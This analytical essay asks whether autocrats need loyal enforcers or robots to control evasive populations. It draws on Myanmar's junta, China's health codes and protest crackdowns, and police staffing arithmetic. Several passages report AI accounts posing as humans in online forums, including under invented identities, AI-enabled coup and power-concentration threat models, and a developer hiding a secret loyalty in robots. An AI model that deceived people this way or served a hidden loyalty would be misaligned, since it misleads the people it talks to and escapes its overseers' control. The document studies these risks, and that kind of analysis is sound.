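The list also limits what police can find at a checkpoint. Mizzima (2026), an independent Myanmar outlet, cites an opposition report that the system holds the details of about 50,000 targeted people. That would be roughly 0.1% of the 52 million citizens whose records the junta says it has uploaded. A courier whom nobody has reported is not on the list, so the tablet gives police no reason to hold him, and they can catch him only by searching his bag or phone.

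In Loikaw, an eastern town the army controls, troops resumed searching phones, bags and vehicles on 26 July 2026, mostly at a bridge and in the main market area. According to Burma News International's *Myanmar Military Resumes Strict Civilian Inspections and Phone Searches in Loikaw* (2026), they detained and fined people who had local gambling apps. Further south, Burma News International's *Tanintharyi Region Checkpoints Extorting Users of VPNs* reports that soldiers took money from people with VPNs, even though a 2025 law had decriminalised personal VPN use. These searches discourage people from carrying a mesh app or a sensitive message, but soldiers looking for reasons to fine people may not be looking for couriers.

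Corruption also creates ways around the controls, and a strict system gives badly paid officials more to sell. A striking teacher in Yangon paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about $16, to find out whether the database listed him. It did not, so he travelled without fear. Another man could not replace a lost identity card because the database had no number for his grandfather, who died in 1956. Frontier Myanmar found that he got the card by paying an immigration officer 250,000 kyat.

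Some officials skip the check. The Young Reporter (2026), a student publication in Hong Kong, describes a woman it calls Scarlett, who feared that an airport scanner would flag her passport and left by the land border with Thailand instead. The officer there leafed through the passport, looked at her and let her through without scanning it.

### Guest lists and night inspections

To find people who avoid the roads, the junta also requires households to report overnight guests. The requirement dates from a British colonial law of 1907. The civilian government repealed the requirement, and the army restored it on 13 February 2021, twelve days after the coup, according to VOA's *Myanmar Army Tightens Laws on Overnight Guests as Police Hunt Protesters* (2021). Burma News International's *Legal action threatened for failure to report overnight guests* adds that officials may inspect homes under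 the same law without a warrant.

The rule makes it dangerous to shelter a friend, which is one of the main things informal groups do for people in hiding. Mizzima reported that inspectors in Yangon's Tamwe township came at about ten at night, chose which streets to enter and fined people 10,000 kyat for each unregistered guest. In Dawei, officials asked for bribes to register guests. Hotels have to keep guest lists too. EU SEE's *Myanmar Intensifies Digital Repression Infrastructure* records that on 8 September 2025 police and soldiers compared hotel guest lists in the temple town of Bagan with the database and arrested several striking nurses and teachers who had come on pilgrimage.

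By November 2026 inspectors had brought the tablets into people's homes. A resident of Yangon's Thingangyun township told DVB that soldiers, police, immigration staff and local officials entered together, photographed everyone in the house and checked their papers against the tablet. The inspections become stricter whenever a new group of conscripts is due. A person close to the military said the draft also gives the teams a chance to detain opponents.

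Inspecting homes takes a great deal of labour. If a team spent 15 minutes on each home and worked three hours a night, it would visit 12 homes a night. A hundred teams would then need 1,000 nights to visit Yangon's roughly 1.2 million homes. The junta can therefore inspect only a sample, and it relies on everyone else's fear that their street may be next.

The junta's pursuit of donors shows the same shortage of people. In September 2026 the authorities said they had identified more than 2,700 people who gave money to a fundraising site linked to the NUG. About 700 used the commercial wallet Wave Pay, 1,000 used NUGPay and 1,000 used the NUG's online bank, according to Outlook India's *Myanmar Arrests 21 Over Alleged Donations To Opposition-Linked Fundraising Platform*. No outsider has verified the figures. If they are right, the NUG's own payment systems did not hide their users as well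 as it had hoped.

The police had arrested 21 of the 2,700, or 0.8%, though they promised more arrests. They could close the Wave Pay accounts remotely and keep the money, but they could not do this to accounts at the NUG's bank. The investigation had begun with tips from the public, so informers did part of the work that people often credit to surveillance technology.

The enforcers are hard to control. On 22 November 2026 Myanmar's defence ministry said it had taken legal action against 102 people for extortion and 97 for unauthorised "forcible conscription". The Straits Times' *Myanmar says it is battling graft in military draft process* quotes a man who paid about $2,000 in bribes but failed to free his brother-in-law from a training base. The bribes let some people escape and ruin others, and the junta gets fewer soldiers and suspects than its patrols pick up.

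### Red codes in Henan

Chinese officials found an easier way to stop particular travellers during the pandemic. On 18 April 2022 customers of several small rural banks, most in the central province of Henan, discovered they could not withdraw their savings. By one count the freeze affected about a million people, and some travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money.

At the time, everyone in China needed a health code, a coloured square in a phone app. People scanned a printed code at the door of a station, hotel or shop and showed the result to staff. Green let them in, and red normally meant quarantine. Depositors who had left home with green codes told Luo (2022) that the codes turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. At least 12 depositors told Sixth Tone that the same thing had happened to them at stations, hotels and other places (*Henan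 Bank Depositors Hit With Red Health Codes*).

A city investigation found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors who posed no health risk. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them. Officials could thus give someone hundreds of kilometres away a red code without sending police to them.

The colour mattered, however, only because somebody checked it at the door. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022) printed a photograph of staff checking passengers' codes at a Zhengzhou station that May. Most such staff were guards, clerks and shop assistants. They did not need to be armed, know anything about the banks or support the government. They had their own reason to turn people away, because the authorities punished businesses that let in someone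 with a red code. If a depositor had pushed past them, they would have had to call the police.

The public was furious, and even state media criticised the officials. On 22 June the city's discipline commission announced punishments for five people, four of them officials, as China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reported. The most senior lost his posts. Codes turned red again in early July, an episode no one has fully explained. Many depositors said theirs went green immediately after they called the city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

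The codes did not keep everyone away, and officials then turned to force. On 10 July hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. Men in white shirts, some of whom appeared to be plain-clothes security officers, beat protesters and dragged them onto buses. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying the smaller depositors, which was part of what the protesters wanted.

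In December 2022 China dropped most of its pandemic rules, and staff stopped checking codes at most doors. After that, a red code would have stopped almost nobody, even though the software and database still existed. The Henan case therefore supports step 3, but it also shows how little force a government may need. A person at a door can enforce the code without loyalty, training or a weapon, as long as refusing entry is a normal part of the work.

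### Phone checks after the protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, north-west China, killed ten people, and many people blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the escape and rescue. Protests spread to Beijing, Shanghai and other cities that weekend. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called on Xi Jinping to step down.

Police responded partly with street checks. Sankaran (2022) reported in *Chinese police searching people's phones for Twitter, Instagram amid Covid protests* that they stopped passers-by at random in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, looked for foreign apps and wrote down the details of people who had them. In some places they made people delete the apps on the spot, according to Yang (2022) in *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones*. An officer had to check each phone in person, and a check could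 fail if the person refused. Radio Free Asia (2024) reported that a man in Chengdu said he had refused to hand over his phone on the subway and the officer had dropped the matter.

Police also traced people after the event. A protester named Zhang wore a balaclava and goggles, and when he noticed plain-clothes officers following him, he changed his jacket in the bushes and lost them. The next day the police called to say that his phone had been in the area, and twenty minutes later three officers were at his door. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a New York Times report, explains that small boxes with antennas imitate a phone tower and record every phone that passes. They could not have recorded Zhang's phone if he had left it at home.

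Another protester, Wang, had taken off his mask for a while. Two days later an officer phoned him, said software had recognised his face and warned him that there would be no second chance. The call took ten minutes. Three officers could make about a hundred such calls in a day but visit perhaps ten homes. The calls frighten people only because officers sometimes do come. In Guangzhou, officers entered one young woman's flat by saying they had come to read the water meter, then took her away with her phone and laptop, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China protester detained for 9 days after rallying against Covid restrictions* (2022).

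The protests ended within days, and Zhang thought the police visits would make it very hard to bring people out again. Protesters who had heard from the police also stopped using VPNs and foreign apps. But the government lifted most lockdown rules on 7 December, so many people had got what they had marched for. The police visits and the lifting of the rules came too close together to separate their effects. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch told Yang that the crackdown might turn some of those questioned into committed activists.

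### What AI adds without a body

#### Recognising faces

Police can use face recognition to identify people in a crowd, including those who carried no phone. The best published error figures come from London's Metropolitan Police, who park camera vans in busy streets and compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. They reported scanning more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. The software raised about 2,000 alerts, ten of them wrong, and officers made 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black.

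Those figures don't include wanted people whom the cameras missed. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2023 with a list of 10,000 people. At one common setting it recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past, and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 of everyone else. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list. With 50,000 names, the size claimed for Myanmar's list, about one person in 1,200 would set off a false alert. A station with 100,000 passengers a day would get about 83 false alerts daily, and about nine correct ones if ten wanted people passed through. London uses a stricter setting, which makes false alerts much rarer but misses more wanted people.

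Officers have to be nearby to act on an alert before the person walks off. Otherwise they get a name to follow up later, as they did with Wang. Errors also matter less to a harsh government than to a court. Lokman Tsui, a researcher at Toronto's Citizen Lab, told Yang that phone tower records can be imprecise but are good enough if the police only want to intimidate. Frightening bystanders who never protested does such a police force little harm, unless it frightens so many that they become angry.

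#### Noticing silence

People may stand out because they have gone offline. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the Uighurs' home region, and found that the system behind it flagged people whose phones had dropped off the network or who avoided smartphones. Officers then had to visit and question them.

A phone going quiet is, by itself, weak evidence that its owner is an activist. Suppose a city has a million phones and 2% of them go quiet on any given day because of flat batteries, travel or broken screens. If 100 activists switch theirs off for a protest, software will list about 20,100 phones, and one in 200 will belong to an activist. Looking for phones that go quiet on three separate protest days removes most of the others. If phones went quiet at random, only 0.02³ × 1,000,000 = 8 ordinary phones would remain. In reality some people hardly ever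 switch their phones on, but software can compare each phone with its own past. Activists can avoid the silence by leaving their phones switched on at home, but the phones then stay suspiciously still.

Changing SIM cards may soon be less effective for evading control in Myanmar. The country now requires travellers landing at its main airports to declare the hardware numbers of unregistered foreign phones. Digital-rights specialists warn that the authorities could then track a phone even after its SIM is changed and disable it remotely, according to the Thai news site MGR Online.

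The number of people a system lists is a poor guide to how many officials detain. According to a leaked bulletin, the system in Xinjiang listed 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges, or 67% in all. Myanmar's junta had arrested 0.8% of the donors it said it had identified. The cases differ in many ways, but Xinjiang had recently recruited tens of thousands of police, and Myanmar's army was short of men. No government has published how many of the people on such lists had done what the software flagged them for.

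#### Spotting money dealers

A hundi broker who uses bank accounts leaves a pattern of many small payments from strangers and regular transfers to a few partners. Simple rules for spotting this pattern flag too many people. Myanmar's threshold of ten transactions a day would catch a busy noodle shop, and banks elsewhere commonly say that more than nine in ten of their money-laundering alerts are false. Machine learning can do better. HSBC said in 2023 that its AI system found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old rules, with 60% fewer alerts. That is the bank's own claim, and nobody outside the bank knows how much crime both methods missed.

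No officer has to act on these alerts, since a bank can freeze an account itself. But false alarms may push honest people into using cash. In September 2025 Thai authorities hunting for scammers' accounts also froze those of ordinary traders, and some shops began to ask for cash. A broker who deals only in cash leaves no bank records. Software might still identify him from his phone calls, but someone would have to find his cash and take it.

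#### Joining groups under false names

Software can now pass as a person in a written chat. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a character, people picked it 73% of the time. Researchers at the University of Zürich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for about four months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor, and users did not expose them. The moderators learned about the accounts only when the researchers told them.

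Police have begun to buy such accounts. In April 2025 the news sites 404 Media and *Wired* reported that an Arizona county had paid $360,000 for Overwatch, a system from the company Massive Blue that runs invented characters who talk to suspects online. The company's examples included a protest activist. The county said the system had not led to any known arrests. The buyers may not have had it long enough, but even a convincing character still has to find someone who has something to reveal.

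Software appeals to governments because it can keep up thousands of false identities and read everything their new friends write, while an officer can keep up only a handful. The software could be misled by a joke or by another infiltrator, and officers would still have to decide whom to visit. Large public groups like Hong Kong's would lose little, since they already assumed that the police were reading.

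Small private groups that accept newcomers online are in more danger. A group that makes newcomers work alongside its members for weeks, as some in Hong Kong did, can keep software out, but it grows slowly and a human infiltrator can still get in. To infiltrate it, the government has to find someone who will join the protesters in the street, convince them for weeks and still report back.

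## If force is needed, does a ruler have to wait for robots?

Software can flag more suspects than most governments can arrest, so control often depends on how many people will make the arrests. In the argument that control needs force, step 4 is that physical enforcement at scale needs loyal people or robots, and step 5 is that a ruler who cannot count on people has to wait for robots.

### Enforcers who can refuse

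An order to search a house or shoot at a crowd has no effect until somebody carries it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken people's influence over institutions, describes two ways this limits governments. Soldiers and police could overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it treats them too badly or does too much harm to the communities they come from. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders.

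South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, met this limit in 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes how staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. A spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed a soldier's rifle. He pulled it free and pointed it at her, but backed down when she asked if he was ashamed. Tokson argues that an automated system would follow the order without hesitating.

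Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that machines would remove this limit. The report points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads some power through society. Robots that can fully replace soldiers could obey one person. Unlike soldiers, they would not need to be persuaded or paid, and they would have no relatives in the crowd. The ruler could later replace his human allies as well. If machines also did the work of strikers, a general strike would lose most of its power.

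In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, to explain why soldiers obey. Soldiers may dislike a government and still arrest its opponents, because each expects the others to do the same and to think badly of anyone who doesn't. Obedience can collapse quickly if enough soldiers start to expect refusals, for example after a rumour that the army is wavering. Such a rumour would not make robots disobey.

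But soldiers who obey because they expect others to obey don't have to be loyal, which weakens step 4. A ruler with an unhappy army may be safe as long as the soldiers can't find out who else would refuse orders. Davidson also thinks a loyal 10% could be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't claim that a ruler has to wait for robots either. They expect AI to help with coups and the slow dismantling of democracy even if no army uses it. Software could replace officials who leak or refuse orders, and pursue a ruler's opponents under laws that the state has too few staff to enforce fully. A ruler with superior hacking tools could break into military channels and make his victory look inevitable. All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, and the systems available when they wrote, in April 2025, fell far short of that.

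Their historical evidence, that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, applies better to seizing power than to controlling a population day to day. Plotters have to hold a few buildings while the rest of the army stands aside. To stop couriers and cash traders, police have to be in thousands of places every day, so they need their colleagues to take part.

### A smaller force with better lists

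Tokson, an American law professor, thinks AI makes autocracy easier partly by reducing the number of officers a commander has to win over. With cameras and software, a ruler can monitor streets that once needed thousands of police and pick out the few people worth arresting. If everyone else knows about the cameras and sees the arrests, a small force may deter as many people as a large one.

Some evidence supports this. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and two other economists, found that in China, weather that usually brings out protesters had less effect where the police had already bought more face-recognition technology. But China has around two million police officers to act on what the cameras find, so the study is weak evidence about a government that is short of police.

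Tokson's most extreme case, in which one person dominates an area without any human allies, requires police robots. In less extreme cases, AI saves more labour in finding people than in arresting them. By September 2026, Myanmar's junta had arrested fewer than one in a hundred of the donors it said it had identified, and identifying more donors would not have changed that.

### How many officers it takes

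Suppose a country has 50 million people and 300 police officers per 100,000, which is close to the world median, for a total of 150,000 officers. Suppose also that each officer works 160 hours a month, and that each person who evades the ruler's controls takes up four officer-hours a month in searches, visits and paperwork.

If 1% of people evade, the 500,000 evaders need 2 million hours of police work, or 12,500 officers. The police could probably manage this by neglecting some other work. If 20% evade, the 10 million evaders need 40 million hours, or 250,000 officers, which is 100,000 more than the country has. The whole force would be busy once 12% of people were evading. If only a fifth of officers could leave their ordinary duties, the limit would be 2.4%.

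Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Officers needed if 1% evade | Officers needed if 20% evade |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours per evader | 12,500 | 250,000 |
| Ten hours, because evaders leave few records | 31,250 | 625,000 |
| One hour, because AI does the rest | 3,125 | 62,500 |
| Police pursue one evader in 50 each month, at 40 hours each | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The hours of enforcement work per evader matter most, and nobody has measured them. AI can cut them sharply if most of the work is looking through records, but hardly at all if most of it is driving to villages and searching bags. People who have moved to cash and couriers leave fewer records to search, so the hours spent on them may rise while AI reduces the hours spent on others.

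The last row of the table depends on fear of arrest. If a ruler pursues one evader in 50 each month, each evader faces a 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22% chance of arrest over a year. Many people would stop evading, and the police would have fewer evaders to pursue. This is the best argument that a small force can be enough. It fails if people can't stop, for example because a family has no other way to buy food, or if the arrests anger more people than they frighten.

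Refusals by the police matter less than one might expect. If 2% of officers refuse to work against evaders for every 1% of the population who evade, the force runs out when 9.7% of people evade, instead of 12%. A sudden collapse of obedience would matter more, because the ruler could lose most of his officers in a day.

Monthly averages also don't show the worst days. If half a million people gather in the capital one afternoon, perhaps a third of the 150,000 officers will be on shift, most of them in other towns.

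### Myanmar's unwilling army

Myanmar's army ran badly short of soldiers after the 2021 coup. In 2023 Ye Myo Hein, a Burmese researcher, estimated that it had only about 70,000 combat soldiers and had lost at least 21,000 people since the coup to death, desertion and defection. That October an alliance of ethnic armed groups began an offensive that overran more than 200 outposts in 90 days, according to E-International Relations' *Myanmar’s Civil War and the Neo-Authoritarian Bloc*. In 2024 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated that the army had lost about 50 towns and described soldiers fleeing into India, Bangladesh and Thailand. Many observers expected the junta to fall.

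The junta responded with conscription. Under a law it brought into force in early 2024, the army can draft men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27 for two years or more, and people who refuse can go to prison for up to five years. The BBC estimates that the junta has conscripted about 100,000 people since then, according to UA.News' *Myanmar ordered to strictly meet conscription quotas*. DVB put the total at more than 135,000 in September 2026. Both figures are larger than the army's whole combat force in 2023.

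The army gets many of these recruits through local officials, who have quotas to fill and have turned recruitment into a business. According to UA.News, Ma Moe San Pan, a Yangon woman, says a relative in the ward office moved her husband to another ward's quota for 4 million kyat. The ward's administrator admits referring him to the army but denies that anyone paid. In August 2026 police held a fire service employee and his son-in-law on suspicion of luring four young men with promises of work in order to sell them as conscripts.

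Guarding the recruits takes soldiers too. In late November 2026, soldiers and militiamen were holding 22 men in a school in the central town of Ye-U while children attended lessons there. Ten of the men escaped, according to *An army of unwilling soldiers* (Khin Yi Yi Zaw, 2026).

Even so, the conscripts fight. Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops* (2026) describes a leaked July 2026 roster for one infantry battalion. Of the 152 people the battalion had sent to the front, 109 were conscripts, 22 were regular soldiers and 11 were officers. The roster came from a captain who had joined the resistance, and one battalion may not be typical. If the roster is genuine, 33 career soldiers were enough to keep 109 unwilling men in the field.

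Few conscripts seem to have changed sides. A group of former soldiers, cited by the American think tank CFR, counted more than 2,000 soldiers, police and conscripts who defected, surrendered or were captured between January and September 2025. That is a little over 200 a month, while the army was taking in perhaps 4,500 conscripts a month. The count leaves out the dead and those who quietly went home, so the true losses are higher. But a man who hates the army may still stay in it if he fears the officer behind him and the other conscripts look as obedient as he does.

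The army has also recovered ground. In April 2026 it retook Falam, a town near the Indian border, after a six-month assault by about 1,000 troops with hundreds of air strikes. The defenders said they had run out of bullets. By August the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, though these made up only 9% of the lost territory, according to the Al Jazeera report in Formosa Deportiva's *Air raids, conscripts and China*. In November it said it had captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases about 120 kilometres from Yangon. Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases* notes that nobody could check the claim independently, but nobody had disputed it.

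Conscription was only one reason for the army's gains. *Misreading Myanmar's War* (Myers, 2026) also points to the army's better drones, Chinese intervention, and the resistance's divisions and lack of weapons. China brokered ceasefires with two of the strongest ethnic armed groups, which freed troops for other fronts. Militias and allied armed groups also helped the army take the six towns it recaptured in 2026, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns*. We cannot tell how the conscripts would have done without this help.

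Myanmar's experience therefore contradicts step 4 as written, because the junta found a third kind of enforcer, people who serve against their will. It also relied on aircraft, which let a few pilots and their ground crews destroy a town that a battalion of reluctant infantry could not take. Pilots also don't see the faces of the people they bomb. The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* reports that attacks killed nearly 80 people, including children, in the last days of November 2026.

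But the army still controls less than half of the country, and Su Mon, an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED, says it has not fully restored its administration in the places it retook. Frightened conscripts can hold a trench while an officer watches them, but they are much less useful for searching homes or tracing money, because that work takes them out of their officers' sight and gives people a chance to bribe them.

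### What police machines can and can't do

China has gone furthest with police robots. In 2025, Tokson described some that patrol public places, scan faces and follow a wanted person until officers arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) expects Chinese robots to move from supporting human officers to arresting dissidents directly, but gives no date.

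American police have bought robot dogs, including one with an arm that can open doors, and a cone-shaped patrol robot that weighs 400 pounds. New York began testing the patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and ended the trial after a few months. The robot could not climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

Remote weapons are further along because they don't have to touch anybody. In 2022 the Israeli army installed a device at a checkpoint in Hebron that lets a distant operator fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi.

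| Task | What machines can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a street | Cameras and drones identify and track people | Deciding whom to pursue |
| Guard an entrance | Gates check faces and stay shut | Stopping people who climb over or push through |
| Break up a crowd | Drones drop tear gas | Holding the street afterwards |
| Stop a suspect | A few robots follow, knock down or net people | Handcuffing, transport and guarding |
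| Search for cash, letters or phones | Scanners find some objects in bags | Checking pockets, linings, drawers and floorboards |

The last row is especially important for offline evasion. A government can hardly control things like banknotes and handwritten notes from an office, because they are small and people hide them in clothes and kitchens. Finding them takes deft hands and a sense of where people hide things, both of which have been very hard to build into robots. An armed machine could order people to empty their bags in front of its camera, which would work at a road block but wouldn't find a note hidden at home.

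Machines can also take prisoners if people fear them enough. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The surviving Russians surrendered, and a drone watched them walk to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. A machine can make an arrest if the suspect cooperates, but someone still has to lock him up and feed him.

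The machines need technicians and operators, who can also refuse orders. The US Air Force once needed about 170 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air around the clock. Small police drones need far fewer, but a ruler who buys them swaps many ordinary officers for a few skilled people who are hard to replace.

### When capable robots might arrive

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they describe different things. Hadshar's article on power concentration cites a late-2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. Grace's team also asked some of the researchers when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions are so close in meaning that the 69-year gap shows neither date deserves much weight. Both forecasts also predate the rapid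 progress AI has made since 2024.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts by 2030 or 2035. The AI they have in mind could also control robots that fully replace soldiers. They cite a rough estimate by the researcher Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot then cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a later article from 2025, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first and robots to take over the physical work afterwards. During that first stage, a ruler would still need people to follow the software's instructions.

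The bank Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that there could be a billion humanoid robots by 2050, with slow growth until the mid-2030s. Elon Musk said that year that his company Tesla might be making a million humanoids a year by about 2030. He has a strong interest in saying so, and Tesla seems to have fallen far short of its 2025 target of several thousand. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, argued in September 2025 that the humanoids then in development would not learn to use their hands well, despite the billions of dollars going into them.

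None of these people forecast police robots in particular. A police robot has a harder job than a factory robot in some ways, because suspects run, hide things and fight back. But a brutal government could still use a robot that did the job badly, because it would not mind much about mistakes such as breaking down the wrong door. If the ruler only wants to frighten people, useful machines could therefore appear years before robots match human officers.

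Once robots are good enough, the number needed is unlikely to hold a ruler back. The 250,000 officers in the staffing example work 40 million hours a month. A robot that ran for 600 hours a month would do the work of nearly four officers, so about 67,000 robots could replace them all. At $18 an hour, the robots would cost $720 million a month, or about $8.6 billion a year, which is roughly three times the official budget of Myanmar's army in 2023. At $1 an hour, they would cost $40 million a month. Human officers on an assumed wage of $200 a month would cost $50 million, so in a poor country even cheap robots would save little money, and a ruler would buy them mainly for their obedience.

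Most rulers would have to import robots and would then depend on a foreign supplier, which may be no more trustworthy than their own soldiers. A company that can update a robot's software can probably also switch the robot off, as SpaceX did with Starlink terminals in Myanmar. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a developer could build in a secret loyalty to itself, which would be very hard to detect.

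### Power without enforcers

Hadshar thinks power could become concentrated without much force. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she was "not centrally imagining this is via building robot armies". She expects the groups with the best AI to turn public opinion against their opponents and to strike deals with others who might stand in their way.

In her example of a future United States, elections continue, but party insiders use AI from large technology companies to choose the candidates. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best state handouts. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. Nobody closes accounts or cuts networks. People could trade eggs with their neighbours and complain in their kitchens about the government, but it would make no difference, because the government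 would no longer need their work or taxes.

This is a serious challenge to step 5, since nobody in the story has to wait for police robots. The story does require very advanced AI, though. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed as it was at the time.

A ruler may also need robots outside the police, to do manual work. Software can replace accountants, but people would keep some power through strikes as long as farms, ports, hospitals and power stations needed their physical labour. This power has limits, since Myanmar's army fought on through the mass strikes of 2021. A government that can pay its soldiers from gas or mineral sales already depends less on its citizens' work, even without AI.

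Hadshar's scenario fits a rich country whose citizens mostly comply. It fits Myanmar much less well, because the junta's opponents have their own territory and guns, and they will not give them up in return for handouts or because of a clever campaign.

### When robots would be the constraint

A ruler would have to wait for robots only if he had few loyal enforcers, evasion was widespread, and evasion would defeat his aim.

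A ruler has to wait for robots only if he has few loyal enforcers and cannot find substitutes. Myanmar's junta had conscripts, militias, allied armed groups, aircraft and Chinese help. Iran's government had volunteers who were willing to shoot. Other rulers have hired foreign fighters or paid one elite unit well enough to frighten the rest. Rulers with none of these options are rare and usually close to losing power.

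Evasion counts as widespread once pursuing it uses up all the hours of the ruler's existing enforcers. In the staffing example, that happened when 12% of the population were evading if police pursued every evader, and at 2.4% if they could spare only a fifth of their officers. If police pursued only a sample, the limit would be far higher. If the whole force pursued one evader in 50 and spent 40 hours on each, police would run out of hours only when 60% of people were evading.

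Whether evasion defeats the ruler depends on what he wants. If he wants to stay in office, he can ignore people who hoard banknotes, as long as they don't organise against him. If he wants to keep critics out of good jobs, he can do so through records alone. But he can't tax every sale if people trade in cash, or wipe out a religion if grandmothers teach prayers at home. For aims like these, he needs to send somebody in person, or at least make a believable threat to do so.

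These conditions are most likely to come together during a revolution, when evasion spreads and soldiers begin to waver. But a revolution can be over before any factory could build the robots needed to stop it. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital six days after the first protests, on the day the army changed sides. A ruler in his position can't wait for robots, because he will fall unless he regains control with the people he has.

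A secure ruler can wait for robots, and he may have the most to gain from them. He could use them to enforce demands that he doesn't make today because they would take too many officers. Suppose the 50 million people in the staffing example live in 11 million homes, and he wants each home inspected for 15 minutes every month to check who is living there. That would take 2.75 million hours a month, or the full-time work of about 17,000 officers if each went alone. He would need about 4,600 robots that could climb stairs and compare faces with a register, or about 9,200 if travel doubled the time.
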